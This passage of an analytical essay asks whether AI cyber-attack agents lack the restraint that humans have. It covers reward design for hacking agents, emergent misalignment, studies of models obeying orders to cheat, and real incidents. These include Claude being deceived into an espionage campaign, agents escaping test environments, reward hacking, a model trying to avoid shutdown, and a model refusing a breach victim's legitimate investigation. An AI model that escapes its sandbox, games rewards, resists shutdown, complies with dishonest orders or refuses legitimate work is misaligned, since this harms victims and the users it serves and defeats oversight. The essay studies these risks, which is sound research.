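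A lack of shared feeling predicts harm only weakly when it occurs without the rest of psychopathy. But the people in these studies with little empathy had other reasons to behave, including fear of prison and habits from growing up among other people. An AI agent may have nothing similar, so the finding doesn't show that an unfeeling agent would be fairly safe. On the other hand, a psychopath often wants money or power for himself, while an agent may have no goal beyond its assigned task, so the task matters a great deal.

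### Artificial empathy

Some engineers have tried to give machines a working substitute for empathy. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack empathy and other capacities that human moral decisions depend on. A machine without empathy could still do some of what empathy does. One example is a small humanoid robot, based on Arkin's governor, for people with early Parkinson's disease and their carers. The robot has to recognise when the relationship between patient and carer starts to go wrong and intervene using rules from occupational therapy manuals, but it doesn't need to feel sympathy for either of them.

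According to *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, Arkin's original military design also included "affective functions", meant to adjust the robot's behaviour after it had done something unethical. Remorse tends to make people more careful after a mistake, and functions like these can give a program that practical benefit without the feeling.

The results on offending suggest that cognitive empathy, which machines can more plausibly imitate, is the more useful kind, but it is also useful to attackers. *Direct and indirect effects of interpersonal callousness on aggression* (2025) notes that psychopaths can be relatively good at understanding other people's emotions and can use this to manipulate and deceive them. An AI agent that can tell from a nurse's emails that she is exhausted could leave her alone, or it could wait until the end of a long night to send her a fake message about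 her shifts. Recognising her exhaustion restrains the agent only if its training or instructions make it give weight to her welfare.

### From weapons to computer networks

After a meeting of experts in 2017, the ICRC explained that its ethical concerns about autonomous weapons are strongest when the weapons target people directly and weaker when they target objects. Most cyber operations target data and machines, so the objection about killing for the right reasons has little force against an agent that copies email, though it has more against one that shuts down a hospital.

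Empathy also restrains people less in a cyber operation, because the operator rarely sees the victims. Replacing a hacker with an AI agent would therefore remove less restraint than replacing a soldier who can see the person in front of him. An agent might even be more careful than the hacker if its developers had trained it to find out what a network was for before acting on it.

Arkin's argument about fear applies less well to hacking. He argues that a robot can wait when a frightened soldier may shoot too soon, because the robot doesn't need to protect itself. A hacker at a desk isn't in that kind of danger. He fears the police, and that fear seems to have helped Ascension get its files back. Arkin's point about anger is easier to apply, since the ALPHV gang dropped its rule against attacking critical infrastructure after the FBI seized its websites. An AI agent has no such grudge, although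 the person in charge of it may.

The effects of cyber operations, unlike those of a bomb, are often reversible, which gives people a chance to correct an agent's mistake. For example, a victim with a key or good backups can recover encrypted files. Harm to patients is harder to reverse. Ireland's health service needed months to recover even with the key, which could not undo the theft of records or the delays in treatment.

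The technical setting is probably the greatest difficulty. Arkin's drone had a map with the hospital marked on it, but a network address doesn't show who depends on the machine behind it. A governor for cyber operations could easily check whether an address was on an approved list, a more exact test than deciding whether a distant figure is a soldier. It would have much more trouble with the fifth step, estimating the harm to bystanders, because that depends on connections the operator may never see. NotPetya spread through such connections from Ukraine to hospitals in Pennsylvania.

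But an operator inside a network may have weeks to find out more, as Conti's attackers did in Ireland, while a drone over a convoy may have only minutes. An AI agent could read many documents in those weeks and learn what each machine was for. Its ability to read does not guarantee that it would look for this information or let it affect what it did.

### What language models can do

Current language models are good at explaining what matters morally. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used a collection of ethical dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. In the original test, models wrote an analysis and lost marks for whatever they left out. Three leading models scored between 68 and 72 percent on a sample of 100 cases. Zhu and Lazar then asked the models to write their own checklists, which covered 84 to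 89 percent of the philosophers' points. Even small models covered more than 80 percent.

A long checklist can cover many points without showing which matter most, and Zhu and Lazar agree that writing one is a different task from organising the points into a sound answer. But the results make it hard to maintain Wilson and Donnelly's claim that AI lacks the contextual reasoning to evaluate human suffering. A current model can give a good answer when asked what might happen if a hospital loses its records.

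The model's answer may not influence what it does. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. It draws on Haas and colleagues' idea of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Purves and colleagues had a similar worry, but researchers can now test for it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that current models lack competence in the strong sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Protecting the clinic's patients would require much less than that, as long as the model's commitments were stable.

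Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether to steal food, and sorted their explanations by a psychologist's scale of moral development. About 86 percent of the explanations appealed to abstract principles such as human rights. Only about a fifth of human adults typically reason this way, and about half appeal mainly to law and social order. The models used nearly the same style for every dilemma. Most models chose actions that broadly matched their explanations, but some appealed to abstract principles and then chose an action that fitted a lower stage of the scale. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling". They use "moral ventriloquism" for their broader hypothesis that training gives models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it. The mismatches are more worrying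 than the high-minded language, which doesn't prove that the reasoning is fake. However, the models only stated their choices in writing, and the study didn't test an agent with tools and a job to finish.

Emotional content also affects models more than it would Arkin's robots. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. Some of the things that distract people may also distract a system trained on human writing, whether or not it feels anything.

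In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that rely on scenarios with the moral features already picked out. They also want to know whether a model notices when it lacks information it needs, as an agent inside an unfamiliar network usually will lack some. Zhu and Lazar found that the leading models could list most of the philosophers' points when asked for a list, but left out more of them when they simply answered. This gap may be important for an agent looking for the minister's mailbox, because it will have a task and a set of tools but probably no request to list such points.

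## How models are trained to hack and how restraint is added or removed

The argument's third premise is that training can make an AI system good at cyber operations without giving it anything that functions as a conscience. Developers train a language model in stages and choose what goes into each one, so they have many chances to add or remove skill and restraint separately.

### From reading code to breaking into systems

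In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text and computer code. This gives it some hacking skill even if nobody intends it, because predicting programs well requires learning how they work, which is a large part of knowing how they can fail. The text also includes published reports of software flaws and a great deal of writing about right and wrong. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Happe and colleagues say the company had not specifically trained it for cybersecurity. The model still completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

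The model later practices, mostly through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task many times, and a program scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts.

Hacking exercises suit this method. An exploit, code or input that takes advantage of a flaw, either works or doesn't, so a program can score thousands of attempts without an expert reading them. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) add that a model trained this way may discover methods that no person has written down. In February 2026 they called such training underexplored because most hacking agents still followed expert-designed workflows. By October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had found security tasks among those it used to train a general-purpose model.

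In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries the same task several times, and the software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every attempt fails, as often happens with hard exercises, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. *Mastermind* (2026) deals with this by giving partial credit for milestones on the way to triggering a flaw. Its exercises come from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects.

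Defenders can use the same technique, which is not inherently offensive but also does nothing to restrain a model. *Minerva* (2026) trained four open-weight models on tasks such as sorting vulnerabilities and interpreting the rules that detect intruders, using a program to check the answers. The models improved on average across 12 tests.

### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves out

The simplest reward for a hacking exercise is:

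R = 1 if the agent reaches the objective, and R = 0 otherwise.

Suppose an exercise simulates the ministry's server, which also holds a clinic's records, and the goal is to get the minister's mail. In one attempt, the agent finds a flaw in the mail software and takes only the mail. In another, it opens the patient files, finds the minister's password in one of them and uses it. In a third, it recognises the patient files, leaves them closed and fails to get in. The attempts score 1, 1 and 0, for an average of two-thirds. Training therefore makes the first two attempts more likely, by the same amount, and makes the third, in which the agent chose not to open the patient files, less likely.

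This reward discourages restraint when it would keep the agent from reaching its objective, and doesn't encourage it otherwise. How much damage this does depends on how often restraint and the objective conflict in the exercises. If an exercise includes no bystanders, the agent can't learn from it to harm them or to spare them.

The reward also depends entirely on what the scoring program checks. Zhuo and colleagues cite research in which agents exploited faults in an exercise instead of solving it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention in August 2026 for escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. This behavior, called reward hacking, would earn full reward in training unless someone had added a check for it.

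An obvious repair is to subtract a penalty for harm to third parties, so that the reward becomes R − λH. Here H is a number for the harm, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) sets how heavily harm counts against success. If using the patient files counts as H = 0.5, the three attempts score as follows:

| Attempt | R | H | R − λH, if λ = 1 | R − λH, if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the mail | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
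| Uses a password from a patient's file | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leaves the files closed and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower penalty, raiding the patient files still scores better than failing. It scores worse only when λH is greater than 1. A smaller penalty is enough if the agent has a decent alternative. If a careful route works 60 percent of the time and the harmful one always works, the careful route scores 0.6 on average and becomes the better choice once λH passes 0.4. If a developer sets λ too high, the agent scores best by doing nothing wherever it might hurt someone, which makes it useless to a hospital that has hired it to test its defences.

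Choosing λ is a moral judgement, but measuring H is the bigger practical difficulty. A simulated clinic has no patients, so someone must decide in advance what each act would have done to real ones. An exercise typically ends when the agent reaches its file, but the worst effects of an attack may come later and somewhere else, as they did after the attack on Change Healthcare. Someone must also score a leaked diagnosis and an hour of server downtime in the same unit. Arkin's team needed a table of such scores for their drone and made up the values.

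An imperfect measure gets worse once a model trains against it. If H counts only files from a folder labelled "patients", the agent can score well by reading the same records in "export_04", or by deleting the log that the scoring program reads. A developer could ask a second model to read each attempt and estimate the harm, but the agent might learn what that model tends to miss. Developers can easily check one part of H, which is whether the agent touched a machine outside an approved list. They can therefore train an agent to stay on approved machines much more easily than to avoid causing harm.

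### How developers add restraint

The most familiar method is refusal training. Developers gather requests the model should decline, then either train it on examples of declining them or reward it for declining them and answering harmless ones. OpenAI began safety training specifically for cyber requests with GPT-5.2, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

Cyber requests are hard for this method to handle because a tester's request and a thief's can be identical. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved towards "safe completions", training the model to give the most useful answer that is still safe rather than simply accept or decline each request. OpenAI found GPT-5 more helpful than o3, an older model with ordinary refusal training, and safer, especially on requests with both good and bad uses. It also found that GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe. The standard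 GPT-5.5, for example, may decline to write a working exploit for a published flaw but offer a scanner that finds machines running the vulnerable version, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

Which requests a model accepts can depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

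Developers can also train a model on written principles, as in constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its choices supply the reward. A principle about protecting people who depend on a system could apply to "export_04" even though nobody listed that folder. But an agent might not apply the principle in the middle of a task, since Zhu and Lazar found that models don't always use the moral knowledge they have.

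Refusals mainly affect whether a model takes part in an operation. An agent that has accepted a job and is already inside a network needs training on how far to go, and examples of declined requests may not teach it much about that.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of attack material

A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning to hack by removing material about attacks from its training data. This adds no ethical limits, but it should make the model less able to do damage.

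Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it announced in October 2026. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material in the general data from the middle of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks, although they were a small part of a programme that covered "hundreds of downstream domains", according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

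For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material at both stages but kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent, and Constantin reports that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent.

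The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. But an attacker can usually choose among several flaws. If the attacker tries two, and success on one is independent of success on the other, the released model would fail on both about 4 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for the unreleased version. The released model also still gained almost 48 points over Kimi K3. Zhuo and colleagues had predicted something like this eight months earlier. They argued that filtering data can't remove the main source of the skill, a general ability to reason about systems and write code, and that an agent with tools can look up what it never learned.

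Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would go beyond what existing models can do in cyber operations, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It didn't claim to have made the model harmless, and it argued that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. In December, the AI Security Institute found that the released model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network.

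Restraint that comes only from training is even less secure in an open-weight model like this. People who run the model can remove its refusals, and the institute has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Models that refuse less

Developers of closed models sometimes weaken a model's refusals, partly because refusals get in the way of lawful work. A penetration tester, for example, has to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and a model that won't attempt this is little help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol still refused some requests, such as testing systems in live use, after the company removed the separate filters around the model. These refusals came from the model's training, so OpenAI had to train another version.

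OpenAI has made several models that refuse fewer requests, which it supplies only to vetted users. GPT-5.4-Cyber, from April 2026, could also analyse compiled software without the source code. With GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May, OpenAI mainly aimed to make the model more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test of skill. In one of the company's examples, a user asks the model to run a harmless command on a live website through a known flaw. The version of GPT-5.5 for approved defenders offers to check the user's own machines instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack and tests it on a local copy. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August and completed 95 percent of a set of high-risk requests, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

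OpenAI also reduces refusals for its internal evaluations, because a test shows little about what a model can do if the model refuses half the tasks. The company acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, The Next Web reported.

GPT-5.5-Cyber comes close to directly demonstrating the third premise. OpenAI changed how willing the model was to attack and left its skill mostly unchanged. Moonshot did roughly the opposite, reducing skill without adding any willingness to refuse. If developers can adjust the two separately, making a model more skilled doesn't by itself make it more restrained, but developers can try to train restraint into a skilled agent.

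### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change behaviour that developers did not mean to change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an example of this, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned finished models, meaning that they trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples. In about 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming.

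The fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned models gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively or expressed hostile aims, although the training examples contained none of this. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model.

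The control groups' results are the most relevant to cyber training. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate educational purpose. So the flaws in the code weren't enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on what adding them unasked implied about the assistant's character. Later research by Wang and colleagues, described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), supports this reading. They found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to a "misaligned persona", and turning these patterns up or down changed how badly the models behaved.

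Other researchers have found that the effect is easier to avoid than it first appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code had learned the task by step 8, when it still answered unrelated questions normally, and was misaligned after 40 steps. Where stopping early meant learning the task less fully, models that had made 75 to 87 percent of the progress were still aligned. The number of parameters that fine-tuning can alter may also matter. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* found the most misalignment when that number was moderate, and less when it was very small or very large. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the effect is forgetting. A model that trains hard on anything new may lose part of its earlier safety training without learning malice from the examples.

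It is harder to confirm that the damage has been repaired. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The misaligned answers almost disappeared in the standard test, but in a programming setting the model still gave a substantial number of them on two of the eight questions. Cyber agents work in programming settings, so a developer who tests one only in ordinary conversation could miss the problem.

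Training a model on insecure code only loosely resembles training it to hack, which relies on reinforcement learning and scores. Experiments on reward hacking are a closer match, but their results are mixed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on its real programming exercises later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced part of this result at the AI Security Institute in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* found that even innocuous cheating led GPT-4.1 to fantasise about dictatorship and try to avoid being shut down. But that study trained the model on written examples of cheating, whereas *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* used reinforcement learning alone and found that the misbehaviour spread only to tasks much like those in training.

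### Whether lawful hacking practice has the same effect

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* warns that a defence ministry could fine-tune a model to stop it refusing too much and accidentally get one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. No ministry has reported this happening. The educational control suggests, however, that a model can practise something dangerous without ill effects if the examples make the purpose plain and acceptable. Authorised penetration testing looks more like that control than like the original experiment, because the agent openly does what the user has asked for. Espionage is a harder case because, although the user asks for it, it consists of deceiving somebody else.

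No published experiment seems to settle the matter. A good one would train three copies of a model for the same amount of time, one on authorised attacks, one on the same attacks without any sign of permission, and one on ordinary programming. Researchers would then ask each copy unrelated questions and place it in a network where the quickest route to its objective would hurt somebody. Moonshot already has two versions of one model, with and without security training. Comparing how they behave, as well as the exploits they produce, would be a good start.

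The nearest evidence on whether offensive training weakens a model's restraint comes from GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI trained it to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by a researcher. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as both more capable and better at keeping within bounds. If so, heavy offensive training need not ruin a model's restraint. Such training could still do harm by itself, because OpenAI trained for restraint at the same time and may have offset some of the damage. Keeping to a permitted list of machines is also the easiest part of restraint for a program to score.

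### The case for training attackers in closed settings

Zhuo and colleagues think defenders should deliberately train offensive agents, mainly for economic reasons. Skilled attackers are scarce, so until now they have either concentrated on valuable targets or used crude tools on everybody else. An attacker with an AI agent can attempt tailored attacks on thousands of small targets and profit even if most fail. If a successful attack brings in $1,000 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the attacker makes money as long as each attempt costs less than $10. Refusals and filters won't stop people who run an open-weight model or train their own, so defenders need to know what such agents will do before facing them.

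To reduce the risk, the proposal would have developers measure how dangerous each version of an agent is and use the result to decide where it can run. The agents would work only in cyber ranges, which are realistic copies of networks, cut off from the internet. Every action would be recorded in a tamper-evident log. Developers would use the agents' findings to write patches and tests, and to build separate defensive agents that could be released.

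Happe and colleagues also want dangerous models kept in isolated environments, with review boards like those for hazardous biology, but they are more pessimistic and expect attackers to benefit more in the short term. They point out that even a small, unoriginal improvement can be worrying if it makes attacks cheaper, because copying and using a language model costs so much less than setting up a biological laboratory. They think research that in principle helps both sides equally may still help attackers first, because defenders have to install patches before they benefit.

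Zhuo and colleagues anticipate the objection that criminals will find AI agents too unreliable. They reply that phishing kits were unreliable at first and still made money. Britain's NCSC has since observed a rise in AI-driven attacks, which supports this argument. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that safety training alone can keep the agents in responsible hands, and suggest controlling access to the system instead.

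The plan relies heavily on isolation, which can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an internal test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports evidence that OpenAI's training inadvertently contributed. The separation between offensive and defensive agents is also doubtful, because an agent that can find a flaw, understand its cause and write a test for the repair knows most of what an attacker needs. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its skill after Moonshot removed the security material, so an agent that learned only defence might still be fairly good at attack.

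The builders of a closed range know what every machine in it is for, an advantage that Zhuo and colleagues don't discuss. The builders could therefore include a clinic, decide which acts would hurt its patients, and deduct points for those acts. This would make H measurable, at least for the bystanders they had thought to include.

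## Whether AI refuses harmful orders that people would refuse

Lori Stroud and some members of Black Basta objected, though late, to what their own side was doing. An organisation that gives the same work to an AI agent loses this check unless the agent also refuses some orders. Developers can train a model to refuse, but that doesn't establish how often it refuses orders that a person would refuse. The most direct comparison between people and models comes from psychology, and it concerns small lies for money rather than hacking.

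### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in four studies. The experiments were based on the idea that people pass up some profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. Delegation might weaken this reluctance in the person who gives the order, and a machine that carries out the order might not have it at all.

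The first two studies looked at the person giving the order. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Researchers have used this task in hundreds of studies, and its results predict fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

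In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. There were three ways to instruct the program, and honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
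| A program trained on examples | Chose among an honest, a partly dishonest and a fully dishonest set of past reports | about 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In the second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. The researchers had predicted that examples and goals would encourage cheating because they let people get a lie without spelling it out. They hadn't expected honesty to drop with explicit rules.

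The figure for goals may exaggerate how dishonest people were. Only the extreme "accuracy" setting counted as honest, so a participant who set the dial one notch short of it was counted as cheating. But another experiment with different labels on the dial gave similar results, and odd wording can't easily explain such a large fall from 95 percent.

This matters for cyber operations because an officer can give an AI agent a goal, such as getting the minister's email, without mentioning the clinic's patients on the same server. The agent might then read a patient's file to find a password without the officer having to order it. However, people usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language rather than with a dial, and the third study found less cheating with ordinary-language instructions.

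### The same orders for people and models

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot on how to report the rolls. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. There was no good evidence that they asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent.

Köbis and colleagues then recruited 975 other people to carry out the instructions, with a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, and gave the same instructions to GPT-4. Neither the people nor the model knew whether an instruction was meant for a person or a machine. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, both obeyed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time. When the writer wanted full cheating (such as "please cheat for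 the maximum"), the people complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent. Many of the people who disobeyed reported the true rolls and gave up the bonus.

The researchers also tested newer models on the requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of them, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent, still almost twice the rate for people. (GPT-4's rate differs slightly from the earlier one because this test used only instructions written for machines and sampled the model more often.)

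Köbis and colleagues then tested whether a warning would help. They tried each of three warnings in two places, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the end of the user's request. The first warning was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The second was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The third was a prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances."

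All six warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three other models still complied with requests to cheat more often than they did anything else, except when the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. This is the least convenient place for a safeguard, because someone has to anticipate the specific misdeed and add the sentence to a request that the user controls, and a user who wants to cheat will leave it out. GPT-4 was also the oldest model, so it is discouraging that it responded best. Köbis and colleagues don't know why it did, but suggest that developers may have optimised later models more strongly to please users.

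### Tax evasion and partial obedience

The dice game has no obvious victim. In the fourth study, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 percent tax on it would go to the Red Cross. Most of them strongly supported the charity. Participants again wrote instructions, which 869 people and the language models carried out.

In the tax game, human agents complied with 26 percent of the requests to declare no income, and the machine agent complied with 61 percent. Both rates were about a third lower than in the dice game, so the more serious setting seems to have affected the models as well as the people. Köbis and colleagues suggest that tax evasion triggered well-known ethical norms in the models. People in this game also asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83 percent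 of their income and a person to declare 85 percent.

When told to declare no income, the machine agent refused outright as often as people did. It declared everything in 35 percent of cases, as did 35 percent of the human agents. But another 39 percent of the people declared part of the income, which the machine did only 4 percent of the time. When the machine didn't refuse outright, it nearly always declared nothing, whereas many of the people seem to have looked for a compromise between the order and their scruples.

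Something similar happened in some of the criminal cases. Black Basta's members attacked the hospital system Ascension but then gave it the decryptor. Taking part and then holding back is less admirable than refusing, but it could make a large difference to a hospital's patients. A test that counts only outright refusals would miss this restraint in both people and models.

### From dice to cyber operations

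The studies support the claim that a model can lack a restraint that many people have, but they are weaker evidence of how large the difference would be in a cyber operation.

The most a participant could gain by cheating at dice was 25 cents. People might refuse more often if obeying an order would endanger patients, or less often if it paid $100,000. The human agents were also a broad sample of the US public recruited online. A ransomware gang or a spy agency chooses its staff, and the people most likely to refuse probably never apply. Replacing a gang's members with AI agents would therefore remove less restraint than replacing the people in the experiment did.

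All four models are now old. The newest, Llama 3.3, dates from December 2024, before OpenAI began its safety training for cyber requests. Developers have also put much more effort into training models to refuse hacking requests than to refuse to lie about die rolls, so a current model might refuse to write ransomware and still misreport a roll.

The effect of refusals on an organisation carries over better. Suppose a manager needs five people for a shameful job and each person asked has a 42 percent chance of accepting. The manager would have to ask about 12 people on average, and the seven who refused would know about the plan and could go to the police or the press. With a model that accepts 93 percent of the time, the manager needs hardly any extra attempts, and a refusal leaves no such witness unless the company that supplies the model is watching.

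Köbis and colleagues also let participants choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An attacker choosing among AI models would presumably pick the most compliant one that could do the job, so that model's refusal rate matters more than the average model's.

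### How often models refuse cyber requests

Köbis and colleagues cite several benchmarks from 2024, including AgentHarm, which tests AI agents rather than chatbots. They take these to show that the leading closed models had strong but imperfect safeguards against a broad range of harmful requests. Narrower tests were less reassuring. In one, researchers found worrying levels of compliance when they asked the models for malicious code.

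The clearest figures for 2026 come from models that a developer has deliberately made more permissive, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Because these figures reflect that decision, they are a poor guide to what the developer's ordinary models would do for a stranger. There are no directly comparable measurements of people and current models on cyber tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap that Köbis and colleagues found has closed.

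Refusals can also hurt victims of cyberattacks, whom a human investigator would be unlikely to turn away. After an agent from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Opus to investigate the breach. Happe and colleagues report that the model refused because of its cyber safeguards, so Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model instead.

A model's refusal rate on malicious requests is hard to interpret without its refusal rate on legitimate ones. If one cyber request in a hundred is malicious, and a model refuses 90 percent of malicious requests and 10 percent of legitimate ones, then out of 10,000 requests it would refuse 90 malicious ones and 990 legitimate ones. About 92 percent of its refusals would affect people doing nothing wrong, which gives the developer a strong reason to loosen the safeguards.

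Malicious users can lie to get past AI models' safeguards. Late in 2025, Google reported that attackers had done this by posing as students or researchers. A model that can judge a request only by its text may help an attacker who lies convincingly and refuse a victim who accurately describes a real attack.

A refusal from a model is also less final than one from a person. Somebody who refuses an order will probably remember it and be suspicious if the same order comes back in different words, but a model that starts a new session usually has no memory of the last one. If it refuses a request 90 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one acceptance. A provider can prevent some of this by monitoring accounts, but that restraint comes from the provider rather than the model.

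### The espionage campaign of 2025

People with no wish to be restrained have already used AI in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. Human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, and the operators stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attacks succeeded against a small number of the targets.

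The group lied to Claude to get around its training to avoid harm. They told it that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and gave it tasks that each looked harmless on its own. The deception worked well enough for the campaign to go ahead. Claude also made mistakes unrelated to ethics. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

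Anthropic stopped the campaign after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts it identified, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It could do this because the group was using a closed model on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic does not seem to have been alerted to the campaign by the model's own judgement.

### JadePuffer

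On 1 July 2026, researchers documented a ransomware attack by an operator that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer. Sysdig assessed the attack as the first known ransomware operation that a language model ran from beginning to end. Paganini (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the agent broke into a server, collected credentials, moved to a separate target, encrypted a database and destroyed data, with nobody at the keyboard.

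People still had to start the attack. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reports, citing NCC Group, another security company, that humans chose the target and prepared the infrastructure. ITPro also qualified Sysdig's claim, noting that the operation had needed a person.

Whether or not the model declined any steps, it finished the attack, and nothing else seems to have stopped it before it caused damage. People had picked the victim and the purpose was extortion, so it would be strange to blame the model for the choice of crime.

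Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought the person behind JadePuffer was unskilled, because the operation had stored no decryption keys and provided no bitcoin address for the ransom. Competent criminals keep the keys because victims won't pay for files they can't recover. Keeping the keys also makes mercy possible. Conti and Black Basta could help hospitals recover because they had working decryptors to give them. JadePuffer's operator could not have helped the victim recover the files, even out of remorse.

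### The Thai finance ministry

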